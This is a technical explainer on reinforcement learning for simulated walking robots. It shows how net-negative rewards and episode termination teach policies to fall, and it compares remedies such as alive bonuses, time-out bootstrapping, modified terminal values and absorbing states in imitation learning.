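# How negative rewards teach simulated walking robots to fall, and what the fixes change

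## Why the sign of the reward matters when an episode can end

A legged robot can learn to walk by reinforcement learning. A program tries out movements, scores the results with a formula, and gradually adjusts the robot's control rule to raise the score. Engineers usually do this in a physics simulator, where falls break nothing and thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once. The formula adds points for walking as commanded and subtracts points for wasted effort, jerky motion and other behaviour that would wear out a real machine. When a robot falls, the simulator ends the attempt and stands the robot up for a new one.

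This arrangement can teach a robot to fall. If the penalties outweigh the rewards, each extra moment the robot stays up lowers its total score, and falling stops the losses by ending the episode. The learning algorithm is working correctly in this case, because under the designer's formula falling scores higher than anything the robot can do yet, and sometimes higher than anything it could ever do. Robotics code contains several standard fixes. Each changes which behaviour scores highest, but not always to the one the designer intended.

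### The training loop

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Their policy, the learned rule that controls the robot, is a neural network. Fifty times a second, it takes in the robot's velocities, joint positions, previous actions and 108 measurements of the terrain around the body, and outputs a target position for each joint. Each 0.02-second interval is one control step, which the physics engine divides into four smaller steps.

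The main experiments simulated 4,096 robots in parallel on one graphics card. After every 24 control steps, the program used the resulting 98,304 samples of experience to update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. After 1,500 updates, which took under 20 minutes, the robots could handle the terrain.

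At each control step the robot receives a step reward, which in this set-up is a weighted sum of nine terms. Two of them make up most of the task reward, which is the positive part. One rewards matching the commanded walking velocity and has weight 1; the other rewards matching the commanded turning rate and has weight 0.5. Both have the form exp(−error²/0.25), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls quickly as the error grows. An error of one metre per second in walking velocity reduces the first term to less than 2 per cent of its maximum. The penalty terms discourage vertical bouncing, pitching and rolling, joint motion, torque, sudden changes in the joint targets, and collisions of the knees or shanks. The ninth term favours long steps by counting the time a foot spends in the air minus half a second, so short steps also reduce the reward.

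The two tracking terms together can add at most 1.5 per step (before a common scaling factor), while most of the penalties grow with the square of what they measure and have no upper limit. The bouncing penalty has weight 4, so a body that moves up or down at half a metre per second loses 1.0, as much as perfect velocity tracking could earn. An untrained network outputs roughly random joint targets, so the robot tracks badly and thrashes. Its reward can therefore easily start out net-negative, meaning that the penalties in a step outweigh the task reward.

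The recipe has changed little since. *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes the training library that grew out of this work. The library now works with the simulation frameworks Isaac Lab, MuJoCo Playground and Genesis, and PPO remains its main algorithm. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms for legged robots, 8,192 simulated robots take steps of 0.02 seconds, and a separate termination penalty applies only on failure. The reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026) has two velocity-tracking terms, two small alive rewards and 19 penalty terms, with most of the sum clipped at zero. As recently as November, *Network-Co-Designed Dynamic Sparsification for Dependable Distributed Robot Learning over 3GPP Networks* (2026) used the same basic pattern of one command-tracking term plus penalties for bouncing, abrupt actions and poor posture.

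An episode is one run of a robot from start to reset, and it can end in two ways. If ANYmal's body touches the ground, the simulator counts a crash and ends the episode as a failure, which is called a termination. If the robot is still going after 20 seconds (1,000 control steps), the simulator ends the episode without counting a failure and resets the robot so that it meets new terrain. This is called a time-out.

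The algorithm does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the return, the sum of step rewards over the episode with later steps counted less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Rudin and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. A constant reward r at every step, continuing forever, has a discounted total of r/(1−γ), or 100r.

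Discounting shrinks future penalties as well as future rewards, and policies exploit this even when the robot doesn't fall. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot had to reach a target by the end of the episode. The task reward came only at the end, while the penalties ran throughout and were larger when the robot moved. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint, because later penalties are discounted more. Falling has a stronger effect than delay because it removes the later penalties altogether.

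### What counts after a fall

By convention, the formula for the return assigns a value of zero to the time after an episode ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way to picture this, with the end of the episode as a state that leads only back to itself and always gives zero reward.

The convention enters training through the critic, a second network that estimates the continuation value, the return the robot can still expect if the episode goes on. Suppose the robot receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The critic then learns to match one of two targets:

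- r + γV(s′), if the episode continues, where V(s′) is the critic's own estimate for the new state
- r alone, if the episode has terminated

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, notes that libraries set the value of a terminal state to zero because zero is supposed to carry no information, and that this holds only if rewards average out to about zero. They rarely do. If rewards are mostly positive, zero is less than the robot would have collected by continuing, so failing looks bad, as the designer intends. If they are mostly negative, and the robot can expect a negative total from continuing, falling looks better than staying up, even when the loss per step is small.

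*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies idealised agents that choose actions to maximise expected reward and can "die", meaning that they receive no further observations and take no further actions. It proves that death has the same value as entering a state with zero reward forever, even though nobody explicitly assigns that zero. It also proves that, if an agent knows its environment perfectly, all rewards are non-negative and some available action has a value other than zero, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative and an action leading to certain death is available, the same agent takes it. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best, because the shift lowers every other reward by one but leaves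 the implicit zero for death unchanged.

Walking rewards combine positive and negative terms, so neither theorem applies to a robot directly. But we can still compare the value of continuing with zero, as the proofs do. Continuing can be worthwhile even when the next few steps bring negative rewards. Suppose a robot stumbles, loses 2 points a step for 20 steps while it recovers, and then earns 0.6 a step indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, the value of continuing is about +12.7, so recovering is better than falling. Falling becomes the better choice only when the total discounted future reward is negative.

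### A running example

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the policy acts 50 times a second. At each step, a beginner earns 0.3 in task reward and loses 0.5 in penalties, while a skilled gait earns 0.9 and loses 0.3.

| Behaviour | Task reward per step | Penalties per step | Step reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner stays up | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −20 |
| Beginner falls after 10 steps | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | about −1.9 |
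| Skilled gait | 0.9 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +60 |

The first and third returns are the step reward times 100. This calculation assumes walking is open-ended, which changes almost nothing because the steps after the thousandth carry less than one part in 20,000 of the total weight. For the fall, ten discounted steps add up to 9.56 full ones, so the return is −0.2 × 9.56, or about −1.9. The beginner therefore gains roughly 18 points by falling within a fifth of a second. Falling after five steps is better still, with a return of about −1.0.

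Many training programs, including the one by Rudin and colleagues, multiply every reward weight by the length of the control step, here 0.02. That would change the three returns to −0.4, −0.04 and +1.2 but keep their order, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best.

Adding a number is another matter. Let a designer add a constant b to the reward at every step. Over an episode of T steps the return gains

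b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = b(1−γ^T)/(1−γ)

If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This would be the case if the simulator kept scoring a fallen robot until a fixed time limit. Falling would then not end the negative rewards.

But when a fall ends the episode, T depends on what the robot does, and so does the gain. For b = 1, an episode of 10 steps gains 9.6 and an episode of 1,000 steps gains almost 100. Adding 0.3 per step to the beginner's reward changes it from −0.2 to +0.1. Staying up is then worth +10 and falling after 10 steps about +1, so staying up now scores higher than falling, where before it scored lower. This happens even though the robot moves exactly as before and the reward contains no new information about how to walk. A positive constant given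 for every step without a fall is called an alive bonus. A negative constant has the opposite effect, and a designer can introduce one without noticing, for instance by writing a task term as "minus the distance from the target" instead of "one minus the distance", which rewards the same motion.

Adding an offset to the reward can change the optimal policy when failure cuts the episode short and the value afterwards stays at zero. These are the tasks in which the sign of the reward causes problems. Kobayashi remarks, citing the theory of reward shaping, that an offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is true if episodes all have the same length or the offset keeps accruing after the end, but not in these tasks.

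### A learning trap or a wrong objective

"The robot learned to fall because the reward was negative" can describe two quite different situations, and people often run them together.

In the running example, the skilled gait is worth +60 and falling about −1.9, so good walking is by far the best policy under the designer's formula. But the beginner cannot walk well yet, and the algorithm learns from what the current policy does, which can lead to a learning trap. Suppose the critic has correctly learned that a beginner who stays up can expect −20, and a random lurch then ends the episode. The result, close to zero, is nearly 20 points better than the critic's estimate, so PPO makes the lurch more likely. Small improvements in footwork also help, but much less than falling does. Losing 0.19 per step instead of 0.20 raises the value of staying up by only one point. As the robot falls more often,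 episodes shrink to a fraction of a second, and the data contain less and less of the longer, steadier movement from which a gait could develop, so nothing in the robot's experience leads it towards the +60 gait.

Suppose the designer multiplies all the penalties by four to get smoother motion, and the best gait the robot can physically manage still earns 0.9 per step but now loses 1.2. Its net reward is −0.3 per step, and walking forever has a return of −30. A robot that flails for ten steps and falls does worse per step than before, earning 0.3 and losing 2.0 for a net of −1.7, but its return is only about −16 because the episode ends after ten steps. Falling is now the better policy, so even a perfect optimiser would fall, and more exploration won't help because there is no better policy to find. The objective itself is wrong, since it ranks falling above walking. The theorem of Martin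 and colleagues about negative rewards concerns this kind of failure. Their agent computes the best policy directly from a known environment, so it cannot get trapped in a worse one.

Falling is optimal only if it scores higher than every alternative, including standing still. A motionless robot incurs no penalty for bouncing or jerky actions, and if its total penalties are close to zero, it may well outscore a robot that falls. Whether it does depends on penalties that continue at rest, such as those for the torque needed to hold up the body or for a crouched posture. A large total penalty on walking is therefore not enough to make falling optimal, and may just produce a robot that stands still.

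The two situations look identical in a video of the simulator, with thousands of robots dropping to the floor. A designer who has a policy that walks acceptably, perhaps from an earlier run with gentler penalties, can tell them apart by scoring it with the same reward formula and comparing its return with the falling policy's. If the walking policy scores higher, the difficulty is in learning to walk, and a temporary change to the reward may be enough, since the original formula is safe to restore once the robot can walk. If it scores lower, restoring the original formula also restores the incentive to fall. Without a walking policy to test, the two situations are harder to tell apart, because a poor score may only mean that nobody has found a good gait yet.

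### Falls and time-outs

So far every episode has ended in a fall, but episodes can also end because time runs out. Whether to count all later reward as zero after a time-out, as after a fall, depends on the purpose of the time limit.

Pardo and colleagues treat separately the case where the time limit is part of the task, as in a race against the clock, and nothing after it should count. They give a toy example with two states. The agent can stay in the first for a reward of 0, or jump to the second for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step and can never leave. The best plan is to jump on the very last step, so that the episode ends before the losses begin. Only an agent that knows how much time remains can do this. The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When the policy received the remaining time as an input, it learned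 to throw itself forward just before the limit. It would hit the ground afterwards, but the return didn't include anything that happened after the limit.

For most walking robots, the time limit is only a convenience of training. The real machine should go on walking, and the reset after 20 seconds just gives the simulated one fresh experience, so zero is the wrong value for what follows a time-out. In the running example, a skilled robot that reaches its time-out has just earned 0.6 and would have gone on to collect about 60 more. Treating the time-out as a termination gives the critic a target of 0.6, but the correct target is 0.6 + 0.99 × 60, which is 60. Pardo and colleagues propose using r alone as the target only when the environment itself ends the episode, and r + γV(s′) everywhere else, including at time-outs. The critic then estimates the reward from the part of the walk that the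 simulator cut off. Learning from one's own estimate in this way is called bootstrapping.

Treating a time-out as a death also distorts the critic's value estimates for earlier steps. Without a clock, the policy and its critic cannot distinguish a stride at step 10 from the same stride at step 990. The critic therefore receives two conflicting targets for the same state, a high one most of the time and a very low one when time runs out, and it settles on a value between them. A limit of 1,000 steps has the same effect on its estimates as a one-in-a-thousand chance of sudden death at every step, whatever the robot does, and it lowers the estimated value of the skilled gait from 60 to about 55. The distortion grows as the robot improves, because a beginner rarely survives until the time limit, while a good walker reaches it in every episode. Pardo and colleagues observed this pattern on several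 simulated bodies. Ordinary PPO at first performed as well as a version that received the remaining time, then levelled off as time-outs became frequent.

They tested the remedy on Hopper and its two-legged counterpart, Walker2d. They trained policies on episodes of at most 300 steps, then let them run for up to a million. PPO with the corrected target clearly outperformed standard PPO. One Hopper policy trained on episodes of at most 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

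The difference between a fall and a time-out mattered especially to Rudin and colleagues because each of their robots contributes only 24 steps to an update. A 20-second episode therefore spans about 40 updates, and time-outs can occur at any point in a batch. The researchers point out that the critic can learn to predict a fall from the body's tilt but cannot predict a time-out when the policy's inputs don't include the elapsed time. Gym, the standard software interface at the time, did not distinguish time-outs from other endings, and some popular PPO implementations ignored the difference. Rudin and colleagues changed the interface to detect time-outs and, whenever one occurred, added the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed to the last reward.

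They then trained robots with and without this correction, on flat and rough terrain. The correction lowered the critic's prediction error and raised total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent on both terrains. Robots could still learn to walk without it, so the mistake reduces performance more than it prevents learning. The correction has since become routine and is built into the library that Schwarke and colleagues maintain.

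Handling time-outs correctly does not discourage falling, though. The reward after a fall still counts as zero, which is right if the robot really cannot continue. For a robot early in training whose net reward is negative, correct time-outs even slightly strengthen the incentive to fall. If time-outs were treated as terminations, each step would carry a small chance of ending the negative rewards, and staying up would appear to be worth −18. When the critic's estimate stands in for the rewards after a time-out, staying up has its full value of −20, while falling is still worth about −1.9.

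## Experiments that isolate the effect: a pendulum and learned rewards of one sign

A walking reward has so many terms that when a robot learns to fall, it is hard to show that the sign of the total reward caused it. Several groups have therefore studied smaller problems with few other possible causes.

### A pendulum with one adjustable number

In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues studied a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. At each step the motor applies a torque τ = θα, where α is the pendulum's lean from vertical in radians and θ is the only number the search can change. Because the policy has only one parameter, the researchers could plot the score, averaged over ten starting angles, across a range of θ and see every peak and valley, which is impossible for a neural network with millions of parameters.

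They scored the pendulum in two ways. The first is a cost to minimise, α² + τ², summed over the steps. The second turns each cost term into a reward between 0 and 1, giving e^(−α²) + e^(−τ²) per step, with the same bell shape as the velocity-tracking terms in the ANYmal reward. Both scores are best when the pendulum is upright with no torque, but the best possible step scores 0 under the cost, while every step scores more than 0 under the reward.

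Without termination, the cost has its true minimum at about θ = −0.1, where the torque roughly cancels gravity. It also has a false minimum near θ = 0, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. A heavier weight on torque makes this false minimum more attractive. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare the hanging pendulum to a simulated humanoid that lies on the ground to save effort. Hanging also earns about half the maximum under the reward formula, because a pendulum at rest at the bottom gets almost nothing for its angle but the full 1 for zero torque.

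The researchers then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2.0 radians, about 115 degrees. Under the reward formula, this removed the false optimum. The pendulum cannot reach the bottom without passing the limit, so it can no longer collect a point per step for hanging there, and if it falls, it loses all the reward it could have earned by staying upright.

Under the cost formula, the same rule created a new false optimum at θ = 0.5. When θ is positive, the motor pushes the pendulum the way it already leans and throws it past the limit, after which no further cost counts. A weaker push would take longer to reach the limit and add more cost for the angle, while a stronger one would add more cost for torque. A rough calculation from the equations of motion shows that the fall with the lowest total cost occurs at about θ = 0.5, where the plot dips. Balancing still scores better,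 so the objective is correct, but learning can get stuck at the dip.

### What exponentiated costs change

An alive bonus or a termination penalty also smooths the pendulum's landscape, but someone has to choose its size. Hämäläinen and colleagues therefore suggest combining termination with rewards instead of costs by default. They add that earlier literature had not stressed the danger of negative rewards enough. The simulated rat in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) follows this pattern. All its reward terms lie between 0 and 1, and it receives an additional reward of 1 for every step until the episode ends, which happens when its trunk touches the ground or tilts by more than 45 degrees.

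Besides changing a cost's sign, exponentiating it can change which behavior scores better. Suppose a pendulum leans by 1 radian on two successive steps, or stands upright on one and leans by 1.41 radians on the other. The squared cost of the angle totals 2 either way, but the exponentiated reward totals 0.74 for the steady lean and 1.14 for the uneven one, so one large error scores better than two moderate ones. As Hämäläinen and colleagues point out, an agent could exploit this by concentrating on some reward terms and giving up on others. On a walking robot, an exponentiated torque penalty, unlike a squared one, can never lower the reward by more than its weight, even if the designer added it to prevent torque peaks.

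The researchers also used CMA-ES, a search method that samples many candidates and shifts towards the better ones, to find the best sequence of torques for a pendulum that starts upright. Averaged over ten runs, the search approached the known optimum more slowly with exponentiated rewards than with squared costs. They left termination out of the published comparison because it made little difference in this test. The result therefore shows how exponentiation slowed the search on a problem where plain costs worked, but provides little evidence about problems where termination makes costs dangerous.

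They also tested termination on a more complex body, a simulated humanoid with 16 joints, by comparing the landscapes with and without a rule that ended episodes when anything but its feet touched the ground. Termination removed local optima, both for fixed action sequences and for a neural network trained with PPO. However, they could plot only random two-dimensional slices through the best solution found, and by their own analysis such slices can miss false optima. The humanoid results support using termination, but the evidence against combining it with costs comes from the pendulum, because they did not compare costs with rewards on the humanoid or try an alive bonus.

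### The same task with ten points subtracted

Kobayashi tested whether learning algorithms end up in the optima shown in the plot, using an inverted double pendulum, a standard balancing task with two linked rods. The task's usual reward is always positive, with a maximum of 10 per step. Kobayashi made a second version with only negative rewards by subtracting 10 from every reward and leaving the rest of the task unchanged. He then trained two algorithms, one based on PPO and one on soft actor-critic (SAC), on both versions, with 12 runs each.

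With the usual value of zero after a failure, the PPO-based algorithm scored 5,501 on average with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. The SAC-based algorithm scored 8,662 and 36. Since a step is worth at most 10 points on the original scale, a score of 36 means the pendulum fell after about four steps. The scores of the 12 runs were almost identical, so a few unlucky runs don't explain the low averages. In a second physics simulator, both algorithms again failed when the rewards were negative.

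Kobayashi's remedy changes the critic's target and leaves the reward alone. When an episode fails, the target is the critic's estimate of the value of continuing, minus a margin, so failure always has a lower value than continuing. With this change, the two algorithms scored 6,020 and 8,132 on the negative version. In the 2025 journal version, Kobayashi reports success on 20 of 24 tasks with varied reward designs, compared with 10 when failure is given the conventional value of zero.

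The effect also appeared on hardware, without any fall. Kobayashi trained a chain of five motorised joints, hanging from a bar, to swing in a coordinated way. The reward was always negative, and an episode ended if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. With the conventional terminal value of zero, the policy learned to exceed the current limit as fast as possible. Each method had only three runs, but the results closely match the simulations.

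### When a network supplies the reward

In imitation learning, nobody writes the reward by hand. The designer provides recordings of an expert, and the algorithm has to work out what to reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does this with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a given step came from the expert. The learner receives more reward the more expert-like its step looks, but someone still has to choose the formula that turns D into a reward. Three common choices look like this:

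| D | −log(1−D) | log D | log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rise with D, so they agree on which of two steps is better. But the first is always positive, the second is always negative, and the third, which researchers call neutral, can be either.

An always-positive reward makes agents delay finishing. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) consider an agent one step from its goal. Suppose an expert-like step earns R and any other step earns 0. Finishing earns R once. Repeatedly taking a wrong step and then a right one earns γR + γ³R + …, or γR/(1−γ²), where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds R when γ is above 0.618, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 50 times R.

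An always-negative reward pushes agents to end episodes early, since every step lowers the total reward, even one that copies the expert perfectly. This is harmless if an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, because the agent will complete the task to end it sooner. But if falling over also ends the episode, the agent may fall instead.

Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. With the positive reward, agents ran every episode to the time limit and almost never completed a task. With the negative reward, they succeeded every time in the two worlds where only the goal ends an episode. In the three worlds that also had wrong exits, such as a door of the wrong colour or a patch of lava, they succeeded 83 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 97 per cent with the neutral reward. In the world with four doors, the negative reward led to shorter episodes and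 fewer successes than the neutral one, as expected if agents sometimes take the nearest exit. With only three training runs per method, the gaps between the negative and neutral rewards are suggestive at most, but the positive reward clearly failed.

But the three formulas differ in shape as well as sign. Freezing the discriminator at D = 0.5 removes that difference, because every step then earns the same amount and the reward contains no information about the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, did this with the positive formula on Hopper. The agent received 0.69 per step whatever it did, and still reached about a third of the expert's score. It beat behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's recorded actions. When Jena and colleagues froze the negative formula in the four-door world, where only the red door counts, the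 agent headed for the nearest door and succeeded 38 per cent of the time.

For a walking robot, lingering means staying on its feet, so the bias of a positive reward works in the designer's favour. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight formulas on standard simulated bodies. Four of them show the pattern, with scores near 1 matching the expert:

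| Reward | Range | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | positive | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| log D | negative | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| log D − log(1−D) | either | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| e^D | 1 to 2.72 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body, works as a control because its episodes all have the same length. The sign of the reward makes no difference there. On the other three bodies, a fall ends the episode, and the robot learns nothing from the always-negative reward.

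The neutral reward fails on these bodies too, although it did best in the grid worlds. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that early in training, the discriminator easily recognises a clumsy learner, so D is low and the neutral reward is negative. Agents then commonly learn to end the episode before they learn to imitate. This is the closest parallel to the beginner in the running example. The neutral reward probably does better in grid worlds because an agent there has to find an exit before it can use one, whereas an untrained walker falls over by accident.

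Wang also ran the comparison with four learning algorithms on another two-legged robot, BipedalWalker. The always-negative formula failed with all four. The neutral formula failed with the two based on PPO and succeeded with the two based on TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience. These results would be expected if falling scores highest under an always-negative reward but is only a local optimum, which some algorithms escape, under a neutral one.

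The reward e^D, in the last row of the table, is always positive but fails completely on Ant, a four-legged body. Wang suspects the cause is the guaranteed reward of 1 per step, which the agent receives even for steps that look nothing like the expert's. A positive reward removes the incentive to fall, but the difference in reward between good and bad steps must still be large enough for the agent to learn from.

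### Giving the end of an episode a value

Kostrikov and colleagues wanted a method that works whichever sign the reward has. They trace both biases to the zero that follows the end of an episode. Their remedy keeps the usual picture of the end as a state that leads only back to itself, called an absorbing state, but the discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. The return of the last step becomes

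r(last step) + γr(absorbing) + γ²r(absorbing) + …

To implement this, they add one extra input to the discriminator, set to 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere.

If the expert never falls, only the learner's recordings contain falls into the absorbing state. The discriminator then gives that state a low D, so with the log D formula, falling brings a large negative reward at every later step instead of ending the negative rewards. If the expert finishes a task quickly, its recordings contain many steps in the absorbing state, and reaching that state becomes attractive to the learner. The demonstrations therefore determine whether ending an episode is good or bad, and the choice of reward formula matters much less.

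In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach for a block as quickly as possible. Without this change, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, while the full method learned the task quickly. The method also beat GAIL on the walking benchmarks within a million steps, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of the reward's sign, because the method also learned from stored experience, which by itself greatly reduces the practice needed. Kostrikov and colleagues also compared the neutral reward with and without the learned absorbing reward, keeping the rest of the method the same.

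In a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the absorbing state by training more than 500,000 agents with randomly sampled settings. Five of their ten tasks had episodes that end early on failure: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and a hand that must not drop a pen. On these tasks, the positive reward did much better than the others without the absorbing state, but adding the absorbing state removed that advantage. The neutral reward then did best when the demonstrations came from a trained agent, with the always-negative log D only marginally behind.

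The formula that had done worst on walking bodies became nearly the best once the time after a fall no longer counted as zero, which is strong evidence that its shape was not the main problem. Orsini and colleagues also conclude that, without the absorbing state, much of the apparent imitation on these tasks came from the bias towards staying up.

Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state covers every kind of ending, so an agent that walks into lava ends in the same state as one that reaches the goal. In their four-door world, the absorbing-state method succeeded only 26 per cent of the time. This weakness matters less for a walking robot, because every termination is a failure, provided the program keeps time-outs separate.

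### Two tasks with three states

Even Hopper is too complicated for checking a piece of code for this bias. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks that test only for it. Each has three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two for ten steps, or step from the second into the third, which ends the episode. Every state gives +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the best plan is to continue the episode, while every state gives −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best plan is to end it as soon as possible. The tasks are close to working examples of the two theorems by Martin and colleagues about agents that seek or avoid death.

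Freire and colleagues ran three publicly available implementations of GAIL on both tasks, with 15 runs each and demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. Although all three were nominally the same algorithm, none reliably copied the expert on both of these very simple tasks. A researcher who tested only on walking benchmarks would have rated the first two highly, and might have attributed their success to imitation.

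An algorithm that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of recordings reached expert level in some runs and did no better than chance in others. It compared segments of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tasks, so it learned nothing and kept whatever reward its random starting weights gave. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a related problem. Adding a constant to a quantity learned from preferences doesn't change how well it fits the data, but if someone then uses that quantity as a reward, the arbitrary constant can make ending an episode desirable or undesirable. The paper suggests adding absorbing states with a reward of zero to the training data, which determines the constant.

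### From one sign to a dozen terms

Kobayashi's shifted rewards, the frozen discriminators and the EarlyTerm tasks together show that if ending the episode counts as zero and all rewards have the same sign, that sign can decide whether an agent stays or quits, even when the reward contains no other information. None of these experiments varies the balance between a dozen hand-written terms on a walking robot, where the total is negative for some movements and positive for others, and changes sign as the robot improves. They therefore give no threshold for how far penalties can outweigh the task reward before training collapses.

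A designer also can't use them to tell which kind of failure has occurred on a particular robot. In a small enough problem, one can calculate the answer. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, has an agent cross a grid with pits that end the episode. When a student sets the reward for a pit to +5, the agent ends up in a pit in all ten runs. An exact calculation shows that the objective still favors the goal, since walking there is worth 6.38 and a pit only about 4.0. The agent finds the pit first, because it is closer, and rarely learns what the goal is worth, so a failure to learn looks like a bad objective. Nobody can do that calculation for a robot with a neural network policy and continuous movement.

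Correcting the balance with a constant may also require careful tuning. *ProRL* (2026) trains a recommendation model that builds a path of suggested items, and positive rewards at every step lead it to build the longest path allowed, about ten items. The researchers tried subtracting a fixed amount from each step's reward, at six settings from 0 to 1, and found that only a very narrow range worked. They expect tuning to be harder with several rewards at once, and their own method instead subtracts an estimate of the average step reward. Recommending items is very different from controlling a robot, but episode length affects the total reward in the same way.

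Designers of walking robots nevertheless often rely on a constant reward. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains a humanoid on a reward with many terms, includes a fixed survival reward at every step and describes it as ensuring a positive offset to the total. A constant can guarantee a positive total only if it exceeds the largest net penalty the other terms can produce. Squared penalties have no upper limit, so whether the constant is large enough depends on how violently the robot can move.

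## Alive bonuses and robots that stand still

An alive bonus is the most direct way to make staying upright worth more than falling. But if the bonus is large, a policy can collect most of the available reward by standing still.

### The bonus in the standard walkers

Researchers often compare learning algorithms on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, four simulated bodies with an alive bonus. The Farama Foundation maintains all four in Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, and calls the bonus a "healthy reward". It sets the bonus at 5 points per step for Humanoid, and its *Hopper*, *Walker2D* and *Ant* pages give a default of 1 for the other three.

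| Body | Bonus per step | Reward per step for moving at 1 m/s | Main conditions for counting as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | torso above 0.7 m and within 0.2 radians (11 degrees) of upright |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | torso between 0.8 and 2 m high and within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | torso between 0.2 and 1 m high |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | torso between 1 and 2 m high |

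An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a Hopper that stands still throughout collects almost 1,000 points and a Humanoid almost 5,000. The Humanoid would have to run at 4 metres a second to earn as much from moving as it does from staying up.

On Hopper and Walker2d, the bonus is far larger than needed to offset the effort penalty. Each joint torque lies between −1 and 1, and the penalty is 0.001 times the sum of their squares, so it can't exceed 0.003 per step for Hopper's three joints or 0.006 for Walker2d's six. Even without a bonus, the reward would be clearly negative only when the robot moved backwards. Ant's effort penalty is much larger because it has a weight of 0.5 and covers eight joints. If an untrained policy picks torques uniformly at random from the whole range, the penalty averages about 1.33 per step, which is more than the bonus, so Ant can start training with a net-negative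 reward.

Until version 5 of these environments, a robot also received the bonus on the step at which it fell. By default, an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the error added one bonus per fall. Robots now get the bonus only while they are healthy, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that they learn faster as a result. One bonus is tiny compared with a return in the thousands, but the robot received it on the step from which the critic learns the value of falling.

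### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested how the size of the bonus affects learning. They used Walker2D in PyBullet, another physics simulator. Its reward also includes forward speed and penalties for effort, needless collisions and joints near their limits. They trained policies with TD3 at bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, with ten runs each. They scored every policy without the bonus, so that a robot could not raise its test score merely by staying up.

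The default bonus of 1 did much better than no bonus or a bonus of 5. Without a bonus, the policies had great difficulty discovering a basic gait and got stuck falling forwards, probably because a toppling robot briefly moves forwards and earns some speed reward without any skill. With a bonus of 5, the robot learned to balance but never stepped forwards.

The experiment shows that a bonus can be too small or too large on the same task, and that each error produces a different failure. It tested only three values on one body with one algorithm, so it doesn't show where between 1 and 5 the bonus becomes too large. Reda and colleagues warn that other algorithms and more realistic robots may behave differently.

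### Why a bonus favours standing

The robot that balanced without stepping may have been stuck in a local optimum, since a good gait would have earned the same bonus plus a reward for speed. But a bonus can also make standing the better choice for a robot that walks fairly well, because standing almost entirely avoids the risk of falling.

Suppose a robot earns r per step and falls with probability p at each step. Its value V, the return it can expect, is this step's reward plus the discounted value of going on, if it is still up:

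V = r + γ(1−p)V, which gives V = r/(1 − γ(1−p))

Walking earns 0.6 per step, as in the running example, but now has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in a fall at each step. At 50 steps a second, that is one fall every four seconds on average. Standing earns 0.2 per step with no risk, and γ is 0.99. Without a bonus, walking is worth 0.6/0.01495, or about 40, which is about twice as much as standing, at 0.2/0.01, or 20.

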